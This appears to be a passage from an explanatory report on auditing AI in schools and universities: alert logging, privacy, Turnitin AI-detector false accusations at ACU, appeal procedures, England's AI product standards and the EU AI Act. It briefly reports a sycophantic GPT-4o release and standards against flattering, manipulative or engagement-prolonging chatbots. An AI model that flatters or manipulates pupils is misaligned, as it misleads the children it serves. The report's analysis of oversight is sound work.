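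How many false alarms a school should tolerate depends on how it responds to alerts. Reaching one pupil in danger may justify eleven false alarms if each leads to a short talk with a counsellor, but it doesn't justify them if each leads to a police visit.

### What a log entry should contain

The Associated Press could calculate the share of Lawrence's alerts that were non-issues only because officials had recorded a judgement on the alerts. A useful log has an entry for every alert, including false ones, and for every crisis the software missed. The example below is from the invented school with the homework chatbot.

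| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 3 November, 21:14 |
| Configuration in force | Model 4.1, prompt 8, filter 32, 2026 policy, 55 of 60 staff trained, two weekday reviewers |
| What the filter flagged | A message about self-harm (text in a separate, restricted file) |
| Reviewer | Safeguarding lead |
| Finding | Real concern; nobody saw the alert until morning |
| Severity | Actual harm: none. Possible harm: serious |
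| Action | Call to parents; counsellor saw the pupil that day; evening rota from 9 November |
| Time taken | 11 hours 6 minutes until someone read it, then 35 minutes until the call |
| Appeal | None |

The configuration field would have helped in the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens. A published list of when each test account was linked and when the conversation began would show how many tests OpenAI's objection affects.

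Severity needs two values because this pupil came to no harm, and recording only harm would make the night's delay look unimportant. The time taken should also be split to show whether a delay came before or after somebody saw the alert. Penda could not establish this for the infant who died. The action field should include anything the software did by itself. In Lawrence, it deleted photographs before any official had looked at them. A school would do better to lock such files until a reviewer decides what to do with them.

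The last field links the entry to any appeal, which the next section covers. If the appeal succeeds, the school should correct the finding, or the software will look more precise than it is. A later section covers incidents that organisations must report by law.

Developers seldom log everything an auditor would want. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source machine-learning projects that used specialist libraries for privacy, fairness, safety or explanation. Of the 5,733 calls to these libraries, 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. The projects generally did not log fairness measures. Counting lines of code is a crude guide to what developers care about, and commercial products like Gaggle may differ. Still, a school should ask its vendor whether it can compare false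 alarms between groups, such as pupils still learning English and everyone else. Without that comparison, the school cannot calculate a fairness indicator for its alerts.

### Learning from near misses

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people use combined data from days or weeks to change the system and prevent future harm. In the example, calling the parents addressed one pupil's situation that evening. The new rota was systemic oversight because it protects the next pupil who writes something similar at night.

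A school can find such changes by sorting its log entries by cause each month and matching each cause to a part of the deployed system that someone can change. Homework caused about a quarter of Lawrence's false alarms, which suggests adjusting the filter. The confusion among mental health staff suggested changes to training, and the non-urgent alerts at night suggested changes to the policy on who receives which alerts and when. Each change can also cause new problems. For example, a filter that ignores essays will miss a pupil who confides in a teacher through an essay, so the school should resend its test messages after changing the settings.

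Air traffic control has learned from near misses for decades. Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, typically five nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically on long-distance routes. If two aircraft come closer than that, officials investigate even if nobody was hurt. These events are far more common than collisions, so they expose weak procedures before anyone dies. American pilots and controllers can also report mistakes in confidence to a system NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for honest mistakes reported promptly.

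A school can copy that protection for its staff. A reviewer who slept through an alert is unlikely to log it if they might lose their job. Other features of aviation are harder to copy. Radar measures the distance between aircraft, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a message shows danger, so a second person should independently judge a sample of the entries. Pilots report on their own work, whereas a school's log describes things children may have written believing nobody else would read them.

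### The cost to pupils' privacy

Pupils can object to such a log even when it is accurate. At a Florida school testing a rival program, Lightspeed Alert, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher, then deleted it. A student journalist told Lurye that they "were taken away like five minutes later". *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes surveillance that now extends to email drafts written off campus, which become grounds for punishment. Monitoring may also defeat its own purpose if pupils who need help stop writing about their problems where the school can see it.

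Chatbots make this worse, because pupils may tell them things they would not put in an email. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations unless they or their parents opt out, and a request to delete data only prevents future use.

A school might delete the text of ordinary conversations after 30 days and keep the log entries, without names or quotations, for several years. Deleting the text reduces the harm from a leak or from someone searching old messages for a reason to punish a pupil. It can also destroy evidence a pupil needs to contest a decision, so deletion should stop for any case under appeal. The vendor needs to delete its copies on the same schedule, though the school may find this hard to check.

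Restricting access also helps. The example keeps the pupil's message in a separate file, and the school could let only its safeguarding staff open that file and could log each time they do. Lawrence sent alerts to people who did not know why they were getting them. The school's access rules do not bind a court or the police, however. In a state with a law like Tennessee's, the school may also have to report a threat that its staff consider a joke.

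Sampling finds common faults, such as a chatbot giving away answers, without the school having to read every conversation. It does little to protect individuals, because a random 1% of the million messages would contain, on average, one of the 100 real dangers. To catch most of the dangers, software has to scan every message, even if people read only the ones it flags.

The school could answer many of the public's questions without exposing a child by publishing, each term, the number of alerts, the share that were false and the typical time to review. Lurye found that companies keep such figures to themselves, and the Associated Press obtained Lawrence's only through a records request. Small numbers can still identify people. If a small school reports one urgent alert in a term, everybody there may know whom it concerned. The school should withhold very low counts or combine several terms.

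These measures mostly govern what happens to the data after a search, but the pupils in Lawrence object to the search itself. To meet that objection, a school would have to scan less. For example, it could monitor the chatbot but not email or personal documents, and accept that it will miss some warnings in them. It should also test any exemption it promises. Administrators in Lawrence could have checked the journalists' exemption in a few minutes by saving a file with an alarming phrase in an exempt account and seeing whether it triggered an alert.

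## Appeals: an Australian university's AI detector and the EU's platform rules

The photography pupils in Lawrence could show that the alarm about their pictures was false only because they had copies on their own devices. An *appeal* is an affected person's request to have a decision reviewed. Appeals can correct mistakes like the one in Lawrence and show auditors errors that staff have not noticed. Both uses depend on how the institution runs its appeals. At the Australian Catholic University (ACU), some students wrongly accused of cheating with AI waited months to clear themselves.

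### Nearly 6,000 cases in a year

Turnitin, which universities have long used to find copied text in essays, added a detector in 2023 that estimates how much of an essay AI wrote. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported from internal documents that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of which concerned AI (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated" but acknowledged that referrals had increased. She said the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the breaches it confirmed involved AI. She would not comment on how many students it had wrongly accused.

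These figures are hard to reconcile. If there were 6,000 referrals and 90% concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. Half of the confirmed breaches did not involve AI, so there can have been at most 600 of those and about 600 confirmed AI breaches, or one in nine of the AI referrals. But dismissing a quarter of all referrals leaves 4,500, far more than the roughly 1,200 breaches that could have been confirmed. Either the internal figures are too high, as Broadley says, or thousands of cases were still open or ended somewhere between dismissal and a confirmed breach, perhaps in ACU's lesser finding of "poor academic practice" for minor misconduct. A count of each outcome would resolve the discrepancy.

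Bergin interviewed several students whom ACU had cleared. One, a final-year nursing student called Madeleine, waited six months for a decision. During that time her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. Students said they heard of the accusation at the end of the semester and had little time to respond. When one complained about the delay, the university replied that ten weeks was well within the time allowed.

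The students also had to supply the evidence. ACU's integrity officers asked them for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories. A paramedic student sent dozens of pages to answer a Turnitin report that had highlighted 84% of his essay. When he asked what other evidence the university had, it sent him the same essay without the highlighting. Broadley regretted the delays and said ACU no longer asks for such material. ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters* lists the possible penalties, which start with compulsory training and include a zero for the unit and, in extremely serious cases, loss of the degree.

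On 12 March 2025, ACU (2025) announced that it would pilot switching off the detector from 17 March. According to Bergin, the university had by then known of problems with the tool for more than a year. Accusations continued without the detector, and in September a student complained online of being accused of using AI to make up a patient's heart rate.

### The detector's error and the university's policy

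ACU's AI detector labelled honest essays as AI-written, and these errors delayed graduation because of how the university responded to the scores. A score could start a formal case, the university withheld results while the case was open, and the student had to disprove the accusation. The university could have changed any of these practices without changing the software.

ACU's written policy was much better than what students experienced. Its *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* (2023) told staff not to rely on the score alone and passed on Turnitin's warning that scores between 1% and 20% were less reliable. The university introduced a new system for lodging cases in April 2024, and its *Introducing SAMMS* told staff that it would accept no AI case in which Turnitin's flag was the only sign. ACU (2024) repeated the rule that August. But Bergin obtained emails and other documents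 indicating that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. Broadley said the university dismissed such cases immediately. An auditor could test both accounts by comparing the opening and closing dates of every case with no other evidence on file.

The additional evidence could be weak too. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* lists invented references, which are a good reason for suspicion, but also "absence of typographical errors". Careful writers make few typing errors, and their prose may also raise the detector's score. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found higher scores for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, in a sample that mixed human and AI-edited writing. If polished prose produces both a high score and an absence of errors, the absence of errors adds little to the evidence from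 the score.

Staff could also misread the score. It estimates the share of the text that AI wrote, so a score of 84% does not mean an 84% chance that the student cheated. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the source of a copied passage, but an AI detector has no source to show. The student therefore has nothing to check the score against and is left trying to prove how they wrote the essay.

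The burden of proof often shifts this way. The ombudsperson at the University of Victoria in Canada calls it "flipping the burden", according to The Martlet's *Report suggests students being treated unfairly in academic misconduct cases*. The University of Melbourne officially treats Turnitin's report as insufficient for an allegation, but students, tutors and advocates told Farrago, its student magazine, that staff often fail to distinguish clearly between a flag and evidence.

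Better software would reduce the number of false accusations, but universities would still need a fair procedure. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of honest essays will flag 500 out of every 100,000. As with the alerts in schools, the harm depends on what happens next, which could be a short talk with a lecturer or a six-month wait for a degree.

### Detectors and writers' first language

The best-known evidence that detectors treat non-native writers unfairly is now mainly of historical interest. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. Their proposed explanation was *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text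 is for a language model to predict. AI tends to write predictable text, and so do learners with a limited vocabulary.

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) tested the same essays on Plagramme, a current commercial detector. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays (95% interval roughly 14% to 32%) and none of the Americans'. The rate for the Chinese students is less than half that of the best detector in 2023, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else must explain the gap. The two sets of essays differ in the writers' ages and the tasks as well as in first language.

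In Czech, the same team found no consistent bias. Plagramme wrongly flagged two of 100 essays by learners and one of 100 by native-speaking schoolchildren. Learners' spelling and grammar mistakes made their writing less predictable than native speakers', the opposite of the English result. A university therefore can't assume that test results in one language hold for another.

Other commercial detectors have done better in English. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions rounds before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence of more false positives among international applicants or people who had submitted English-test scores. They counted only essays that GPTZero classed as AI-written with high confidence, so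 a university using a looser setting should expect more errors. Karr and colleagues found that neither GPTZero nor Pangram flagged any of 306 published research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. That puts the false-positive rate for such abstracts below about 1%, though the rate for student essays may differ.

Freely available detectors vary far more. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 on 41,743 essays by American pupils, about a quarter of them by English learners. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays as AI-written. After allowing for essay length, perplexity and pupils' other characteristics, four detectors showed a difference that was statistically significant and large enough to matter. Two of those four were worse than guessing at telling AI text from human text. Desklib, the most accurate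 of the 16, gave learners and other pupils almost the same average score.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers wrote before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. The study had no native writers for comparison, so this is evidence that the detectors are unreliable, but not that they are biased against non-native writers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas in which open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for AI text. When the auditors capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still detect AI writing.

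The size of the gap depends on the product, the setting and the language, so AI detectors can no longer be described as uniformly biased. None of these tests included Turnitin. The company reported that its detector had a significant gap only on texts under 300 words, which is shorter than it recommends. It is therefore unknown whether ACU's international students faced more false flags. ACU could have found out by running the detector on essays its students submitted before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and comparing the results by first language.

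A detector with the same false positive rate for every group can still lead to more accusations against one of them. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the wording of existing abstracts, and the two commercial detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results. A student with weak English might use AI in the same way on an essay whose ideas are entirely their own. The detector would be correct to flag the wording, but whether the student had cheated would depend on the university's rules. ACU prohibits unauthorised AI, paraphrasing and translation tools. Under such a ban, non-native writers may face more cases because they have more use for these tools. In the admissions study, 69.3% of international applicants in the latest round submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants.

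Relying on people's instincts instead would also lead to errors. Human experts in Stowe and colleagues' study were right only 45% to 53% of the time, though they showed no significant bias against any group. Admissions officers in the other study did better, but were still far less accurate than commercial detectors.

### The EU's rules for platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, in full effect since February 2024, gives people a right to appeal *content moderation*, meaning the blocking, flagging or restricting of what they write. It binds online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok but not universities in their decisions about students, so an accused student could not rely on it even in Europe. It is still a detailed model of an appeal procedure that ACU's students lacked.

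Under Article 17 of the EU's platform rules, a company that removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account must tell the user why, no later than when the restriction starts. It must give the facts it relied on and the law or rule it thinks the user broke. It must also say whether software found the content or made the decision, and explain how to challenge it. The main exception is bulk commercial spam. An essay with the highlighting removed would fall far short of these requirements.

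Under Article 20, users have at least six months to file an internal complaint with the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay. It may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Their complaints help an audit find posts that were wrongly left up, since the people who posted them have no reason to appeal.

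Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body charges them little or nothing and normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind the platform, and either side can still go to court. Small companies are exempt from this rule and from the one on internal complaints.

Platforms must regularly publish how many complaints they received, how long they typically took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. They must also estimate the error rate of their automated tools. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy of those tools by official EU language. A comparison by language would have been useful for AI detectors in 2023, although this one covers the language of the post, not the writer's first language.

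The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses. According to the European Commission, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Students in some countries can also complain to an outside body, such as the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) in England and Wales, which published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use in July 2025. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes an autistic student who got a mark of zero and argued that the software was biased against their writing style. The software had flagged an earlier essay that the university later accepted as the student's own work. The OIA found that the university had not properly considered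 the student's points or planning notes. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

In another case in the OIA's *Case Summaries*, a university had not looked at an international student's notes and drafts, although its own procedures called for this. It also had not considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA recommended that the university start again and give the student all the relevant information. Australia's equivalent of the OIA, the National Student Ombudsman, began work on 1 February 2025, about six weeks before ACU switched off its detector.

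### From one appeal to a changed rule

An appeal that only clears one person leaves the next person exposed to the same mistake. To prevent this, the institution has to carry the result back to whichever part of the deployed system caused the error. The invented school with the homework chatbot might handle a case like this:

1. **Decision.** A pupil asks the chatbot how quickly the poison in *Romeo and Juliet* would work. The filter flags the message and locks her account for a week.
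2. **Reason.** She immediately gets a notice that quotes her message, names the rule, explains that software made the decision and tells her how to appeal.
3. **Appeal.** She replies that the question was for her English homework. The school unlocks the account while it considers the appeal, because it sees no sign of danger.
4. **Human review.** A teacher who had no part in the first decision reads the whole conversation and overturns the lock within two school days.
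5. **Corrected log.** The teacher changes the entry from a violation to a false alarm and gives the cause as literature homework.
6. **Change.** At the end of the month, the safeguarding lead finds eleven similar cases. The school changes its policy so that such a flag leads to a check by a member of staff before any lock, then resends its test messages.

The last step depends on the cause. If the filter flags too many harmless messages, the school can raise its threshold or ask the vendor for a better filter. If the chatbot's replies steer pupils towards forbidden subjects, the prompt needs changing. If two reviewers keep disagreeing about similar messages, they need training or a clearer rule. In the example, the flag was understandable, but an automatic week-long lock was too severe.

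ACU made a change of this kind, though late, when it dropped the detector. Other Australian universities have followed. Curtin University (2025) announced that it would disable Turnitin's AI detection in 2026. The University of New England (UNE) planned to do so on 18 February 2026 and also changed its assessments. UNE says that students may use AI freely in learning tasks and that it verifies their ability through assessments held in controlled conditions. This removes most of the need for a detector but requires more supervised assessment, as did the university trial in an earlier section.

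### How to read an overturn rate

Suppose a university makes 1,000 decisions against students in a year. Students appeal 100 of them, and reviewers overturn 40. The overturn rate is 40%, but the share of all 1,000 decisions that were wrong is probably lower, because students with a good case are more likely to appeal. The number of wrong decisions is probably higher than 40, because some students with a good case don't appeal.

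To estimate the rest, an auditor takes a random sample of 90 of the 900 decisions that nobody appealed and has reviewers examine them in the same way. They find that nine were wrong, or 10%. Applied to all 900, that implies about 90 further errors:

40 + (9/90 × 900) = 130

The university therefore got about 13% of its decisions wrong, and appeals revealed fewer than a third of the mistakes. The estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the sample, using the approximation from the first section, runs from about 4% to 16%. That puts the total number of mistakes between about 75 and 185, and even the low end is well above the 40 that appeals revealed. The calculation assumes that reviewers judge correctly, so they should not know which decisions students appealed.

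The overturn rate is even less reliable for comparing groups. Suppose that half of the 1,000 decisions concern students whose first language is English, and that these students appeal three times as often as the others.

| | English first language | Other first language |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 500 | 500 |
| Appealed | 75 | 25 |
| Overturned | 30 (40%) | 10 (40%) |
| Not appealed, checked at random | 42 | 48 |
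| Found wrong in the check | 1 | 8 |
| Estimated errors in total | About 40 (8%) | About 90 (18%) |

The random check implies that the university wrongly penalises non-native speakers more than twice as often as native speakers. The appeals data don't show this gap, because both groups have an overturn rate of 40% and most of the overturned decisions involve native speakers. If the two groups had the same error rate among decisions that nobody appealed, a difference as uneven as one against eight would occur about 3% of the time. The auditor should take a larger sample before putting a figure on the gap, but already has good reason to investigate it. A later section explains how to turn such a difference into a fairness indicator.

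Students might not appeal a wrong decision because they don't understand the letter, don't know the deadline or haven't kept their drafts. The paramedic student told Bergin that, faced with the cost of repeating a unit, "you just do what they want". UWA's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes how distressing the investigation itself is, and some students may accept a small penalty to end it. The OIA's *Casework note* reports that it still receives few complaints about AI, but this alone can't show that universities seldom make mistakes.

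The overturn rate can also change when the quality of decisions stays the same. If the university shortened the deadline and only the 50 students with the strongest cases appealed, reviewers might overturn 30 decisions. The rate would rise to 60%, although the original decisions would be no worse and ten more students would lose their remedy. If reviewers became reluctant to contradict their colleagues, the rate would fall and the university might report an improvement. The 52% for platforms has the same limitation, because platforms make billions of moderation decisions and the 1,800 or so disputes came from users persistent enough to pursue them.

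An institution should therefore publish the numbers of decisions, appeals and reversals together, with the typical waiting time and the result of the random check. At 20 minutes a file, checking 90 decisions would take 30 hours. A university that can't spare the time could check fewer files each term and combine the results over a year, as long as it notes any change of detector or policy in between. It should lift the penalties of the nine students whose cases were wrongly decided, without requiring them to appeal. The auditor can then look for errors with the same cause in the unsampled decisions, for example by reviewing every case that rested on a detector score alone.

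## Rules for the whole system: England's school standards and the EU AI Act

The Lawrence school district and the Australian Catholic University largely decided for themselves what to check and record. Governments have started to make some of these decisions for institutions. England's Department for Education has published safety standards for AI products in schools and plans to certify products, while the European Union has put monitoring and incident reports into law. Both the standards and the law cover the software in much more detail than the people who use it.

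### What England expects of suppliers

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, first published on 22 January 2025, sets product safety standards for tools used in schools and colleges. On 19 January 2026 the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Bridget Phillipson, then Education Secretary, said that "high profile cases" had alerted people to a possible link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm, according to Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (2026). The standards are guidance rather than law and are mainly for suppliers, but following them may help a school meet its legal duties on safeguarding, data protection and equality.

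A product for pupils should log their prompts and its responses, and alert a member of staff when a pupil looks for harmful material or discloses something that suggests danger. Before the product goes live, the school has to enter contact details for its designated safeguarding lead, the person responsible for child protection, and the supplier has to confirm them. This requirement might have prevented some of the confusion among staff in Lawrence.

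High-risk alerts must reach the safeguarding lead "within an agreed timescale", but the department sets no maximum time and doesn't require anyone to be on duty. The invented school's chatbot could have met this standard even though nobody read the alert until morning. Products should also produce reports on attempts to reach prohibited content. These reports should be understandable to non-experts and add little to their workload.

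Under the standards, suppliers should test each new version or model for safety before release, with a diverse and realistic range of users. The department asks for "sufficient" testing but doesn't define it. OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before release, but had no test for sycophancy. The standards' new section on manipulation makes that omission less likely because it rules out flattery. It also rules out unjustified confidence, using guilt or fear to motivate pupils, and designs that prolong use to raise revenue.

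The supplier also needs a formal complaints mechanism for resolving safety problems quickly. When the product blocks something, pupils should get an immediate, age-appropriate explanation. Unlike the EU's appeal rules for platforms, the standards don't set a deadline for answering a pupil's complaint or provide for an outside reviewer.

### Hints, time limits and signs of distress

Under the section on cognitive development, suppliers should not provide final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. The product should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a first step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. These rules resemble the GPT Tutor prompt from the Turkish trial, where the chatbot that gave full answers seemed to lower exam marks. A "genuine" attempt is hard to define, since a pupil can type any number to unlock the solution.

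Products should discourage emotional dependence by avoiding phrases such as "I think" and names or avatars that suggest a person, except in short role-plays such as language practice. The talking avatar in the ELEVATE prototype would probably fail this standard. Products should also have time limits that pupils cannot bypass. When a pupil reaches the limit, the session ends and stays locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason.

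The mental health section lists signs of distress that a product should detect, including mentions of suicide or self-harm, references to conditions such as depression or psychosis, a sudden rise in requests for help, heavy use at night and repeated refusal to end a session. Depending on the signs, the product should point the pupil to support pages or alert the safeguarding lead, and it should always direct the pupil to human help.

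These standards can conflict. Suppose a pupil mentions self-harm at 11 pm and reaches the time limit a minute later. Locking the session meets the time-limit standard but may cut off the message that directs the pupil to help. Separate tests of the time limit and the distress detector would both pass and miss this conflict, so an auditor should test them together.

The department also sets no limit on false alerts. A sixth-form psychology class will type "psychosis" and "depression" many times a week, and homework caused many of the false alarms in Lawrence.

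### Counting requests to do the work

The department uses the term *cognitive offloading* for pupils handing their thinking over to the system. It gives four examples of actions that a product should detect:

- clicking a button that reveals a full solution
- pasting text into an answer box
- accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in most of the answer
- using an option such as "complete this for me"

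Products should report to teachers both how often pupils ask for this and how much of it they get. The two figures help to locate a problem. Suppose the invented school's chatbot has 400 sessions in each of September and October, and pupils ask it to do the work in 120 of them each month. If it complies 12 times in September and 60 times in October, the chatbot's behaviour has changed, and the school should look first at prompt 8, which came into force on 6 October. If requests rise while the chatbot still refuses 90% of them, the cause is more likely to be the homework or the advice pupils have received.

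The four examples are all actions in the software's interface, but pupils can also type "what is the answer?", as many did in Turkey. Pasting is an unreliable sign too. A pupil who drafts answers in a word processor, perhaps because of dyslexia, will paste in their own work, and a pupil can retype another chatbot's answer without pasting anything.

Such errors also distort trends. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the sessions with offloading and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true rate is 10%, the reported rate will be

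0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%

If the true rate then halves to 5%, the reported rate falls only to 8.75%, so a 50% drop looks like a 30% drop. Staff can correct for this by reading a random sample of sessions and estimating both error rates. Even an accurate count would measure behaviour rather than learning.

Teachers should also receive figures on how long each pupil uses the product and how much personal or emotional information the pupil shares, without seeing the messages. The department tells suppliers to store as little data as possible and restrict access to it. Even so, a pupil who writes about a divorce at home may not want a teacher to know that they confide in the software at all.

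### Which parts the standards cover

The department groups its standards by subject, but the table sorts the main ones by the part of the deployed system they affect. Some could go in more than one row, since a supplier might get a chatbot to give hints by changing its prompt or by retraining the model.

| Part | What the department expects | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Safety tests before each release; resistance to attempts to get round its limits | Supplier |
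| System prompt | Hints before answers; no flattery; no suggestion that the product is a person | Supplier |
| Filter | Blocking of harmful content in several languages and in images, throughout a conversation | Supplier |
| Policy | Time limits; teacher approval or another obstacle before pupils reach modes with full solutions; a complaints mechanism | Supplier, with some choices for the school |
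| User training | Nothing for teachers; child-safety training for the supplier's technical staff | Supplier |
| Reviewers | A named safeguarding lead to receive alerts; reports for teachers | Supplier and school |

The most obvious gap is in user training, though separate standards may fill it. In August 2026 the department awarded a consultancy a £300,000 contract to develop national standards for how teachers use AI, according to Tes's *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026). Penda's experience suggests that the standards should cover coaching after the initial course.

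The department also doesn't ask for error rates by group, although it says suppliers should adjust filters for pupils with special educational needs and refers them to equality law. A product could wrongly flag pupils who are still learning English twice as often as their classmates, and none of the required reports would show it.

The department's standards partly address learning outcomes. Suppliers should publish a plan for the product's impact on child development, with hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. But each supplier chooses its own measures, and none has to compare pupils who use the product with pupils who don't have it.

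Products should block harmful content "effectively and reliably", but the department sets no acceptable error rate, so each school has to choose its own thresholds, as ETSI's procedure requires. The rule on new versions covers only the supplier's releases. A teacher who rewrites the system prompt also creates a new version, but no standard requires the school to test it.

### Certifying products

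Suppliers currently judge their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard nine days after the January update. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards. The table may well be accurate, but a school would have to take Teachmate's word for it. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet the new standards.

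Some evidence supports these doubts. The EDDS Institute, which audits education technology, examined ten widely used platforms in the UK between September and December 2025. It told a parliamentary inquiry that suppliers typically offered documents and policy statements as proof of compliance, rather than working controls that an auditor could verify. Several could not show basics such as a completed data protection assessment or a clear division of responsibility for pupils' data. The institute did not name the platforms, so outsiders can't check its findings, and it would probably benefit if the government required more audits. Its sample is also too small to show how common the problem is.

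The government earlier rejected clear standards for classroom technology and agreed only to "consider consulting" on certification, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. The Department for Education has now opened that consultation. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the department would run the scheme itself and certify products that meet its safety requirements. Ministers may legally require suppliers to participate if too few join. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) lists AI tutors, platforms for special educational needs and schools' management information systems among the products covered.

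A certificate's usefulness to an auditor depends on the evidence behind it and, just as much, on how the scheme treats updates. If suppliers only had to submit documents, the scheme could approve the kind of product that worried the EDDS Institute. If the certificate covered only the version that the department tested in September, it would no longer apply to the invented school's chatbot on 20 October, when the vendor replaced model 4.0 with 4.1. If it carried over automatically, nobody would have checked the product that pupils were using. The compromise suggested earlier for a school's own audits would work here too, with a quick check after every update and a full one after major changes.

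Existing schemes have similar limits. The UK Safer Internet Centre accredits school filters, but it warns in a statement republished as Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that accreditation is no guarantee and does not cover monitoring, so schools still need to test what they use.

A safety certificate would also not show whether a product teaches anything. In a debate on 3 February 2026, a member of the House of Lords objected that the planned scheme did not guarantee learning outcomes, and said that schools were adopting products far faster than anyone was examining them (Parallel Parliament, *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate*, 2026).

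The government's position on chatbots is less clear. According to Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026), the education minister Paul Waugh said on 3 November 2026 that schools wanted to be certain their products were safe and that the government was working on a code of practice. Two weeks later, after a Conservative question about potential harm, he said that schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). Taken literally, this contradicts his department's standards, which list personal tutors and chatbots among the intended uses. He may have meant only general-purpose chatbots and not products designed for schools, but a head deciding whether to buy a homework chatbot needs to know whether he did.

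### Microsoft's contract terms in the United States

American school districts can get some protection through contracts. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* describes ten principles that the American Federation of Teachers, a teachers' union, drew up and Microsoft adopted in September 2026. On 2 December the company added a plain-language guide for parents that explains how schools use its AI tools and what controls educators have. Anthropic has also adopted the principles, which Microsoft presents as a stopgap until lawmakers act.

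The terms forbid Microsoft from training AI models on data from students or educators, and from offering "companion-style" chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment. Microsoft must also report a data breach within 72 hours. A district that adds the terms to its contract can end the contract or seek damages if Microsoft breaks them. The department's guidance alone doesn't give an English school these remedies, but the school could ask its supplier to write the standards into the contract.

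A district can use these remedies only if it discovers the breach. It can test whether a chatbot is companion-style by talking to it, but it can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether Microsoft has trained a model on its students' essays. The district or an independent auditor would need access to the company's records to find that out.

About two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest by December. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns against AI in classrooms, called the terms "a giant nothingburger" because they did not adequately address students' wellbeing and learning. New York City has suspended student-facing AI tools in elementary and middle schools for a year, and Los Angeles has restricted AI for students of all ages.

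Districts may have little bargaining power with a large supplier. Keierleber reports that Google told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, and that 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its main duties on *high-risk* uses. In education, these include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes (including when the results are used to steer a student's learning), deciding what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating during tests. A chatbot that marks pupils' work and chooses their next lessons is probably high-risk, but one that only gives homework hints may not be. The European Commission published draft guidelines on which uses count as high-risk in May 2026 and must finish them by August 2027, according to the Future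 of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, such as a school or university, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use; assign trained people to oversee the system; monitor it; keep its automatic logs for at least six months |
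| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, under a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days, or ten after a death |

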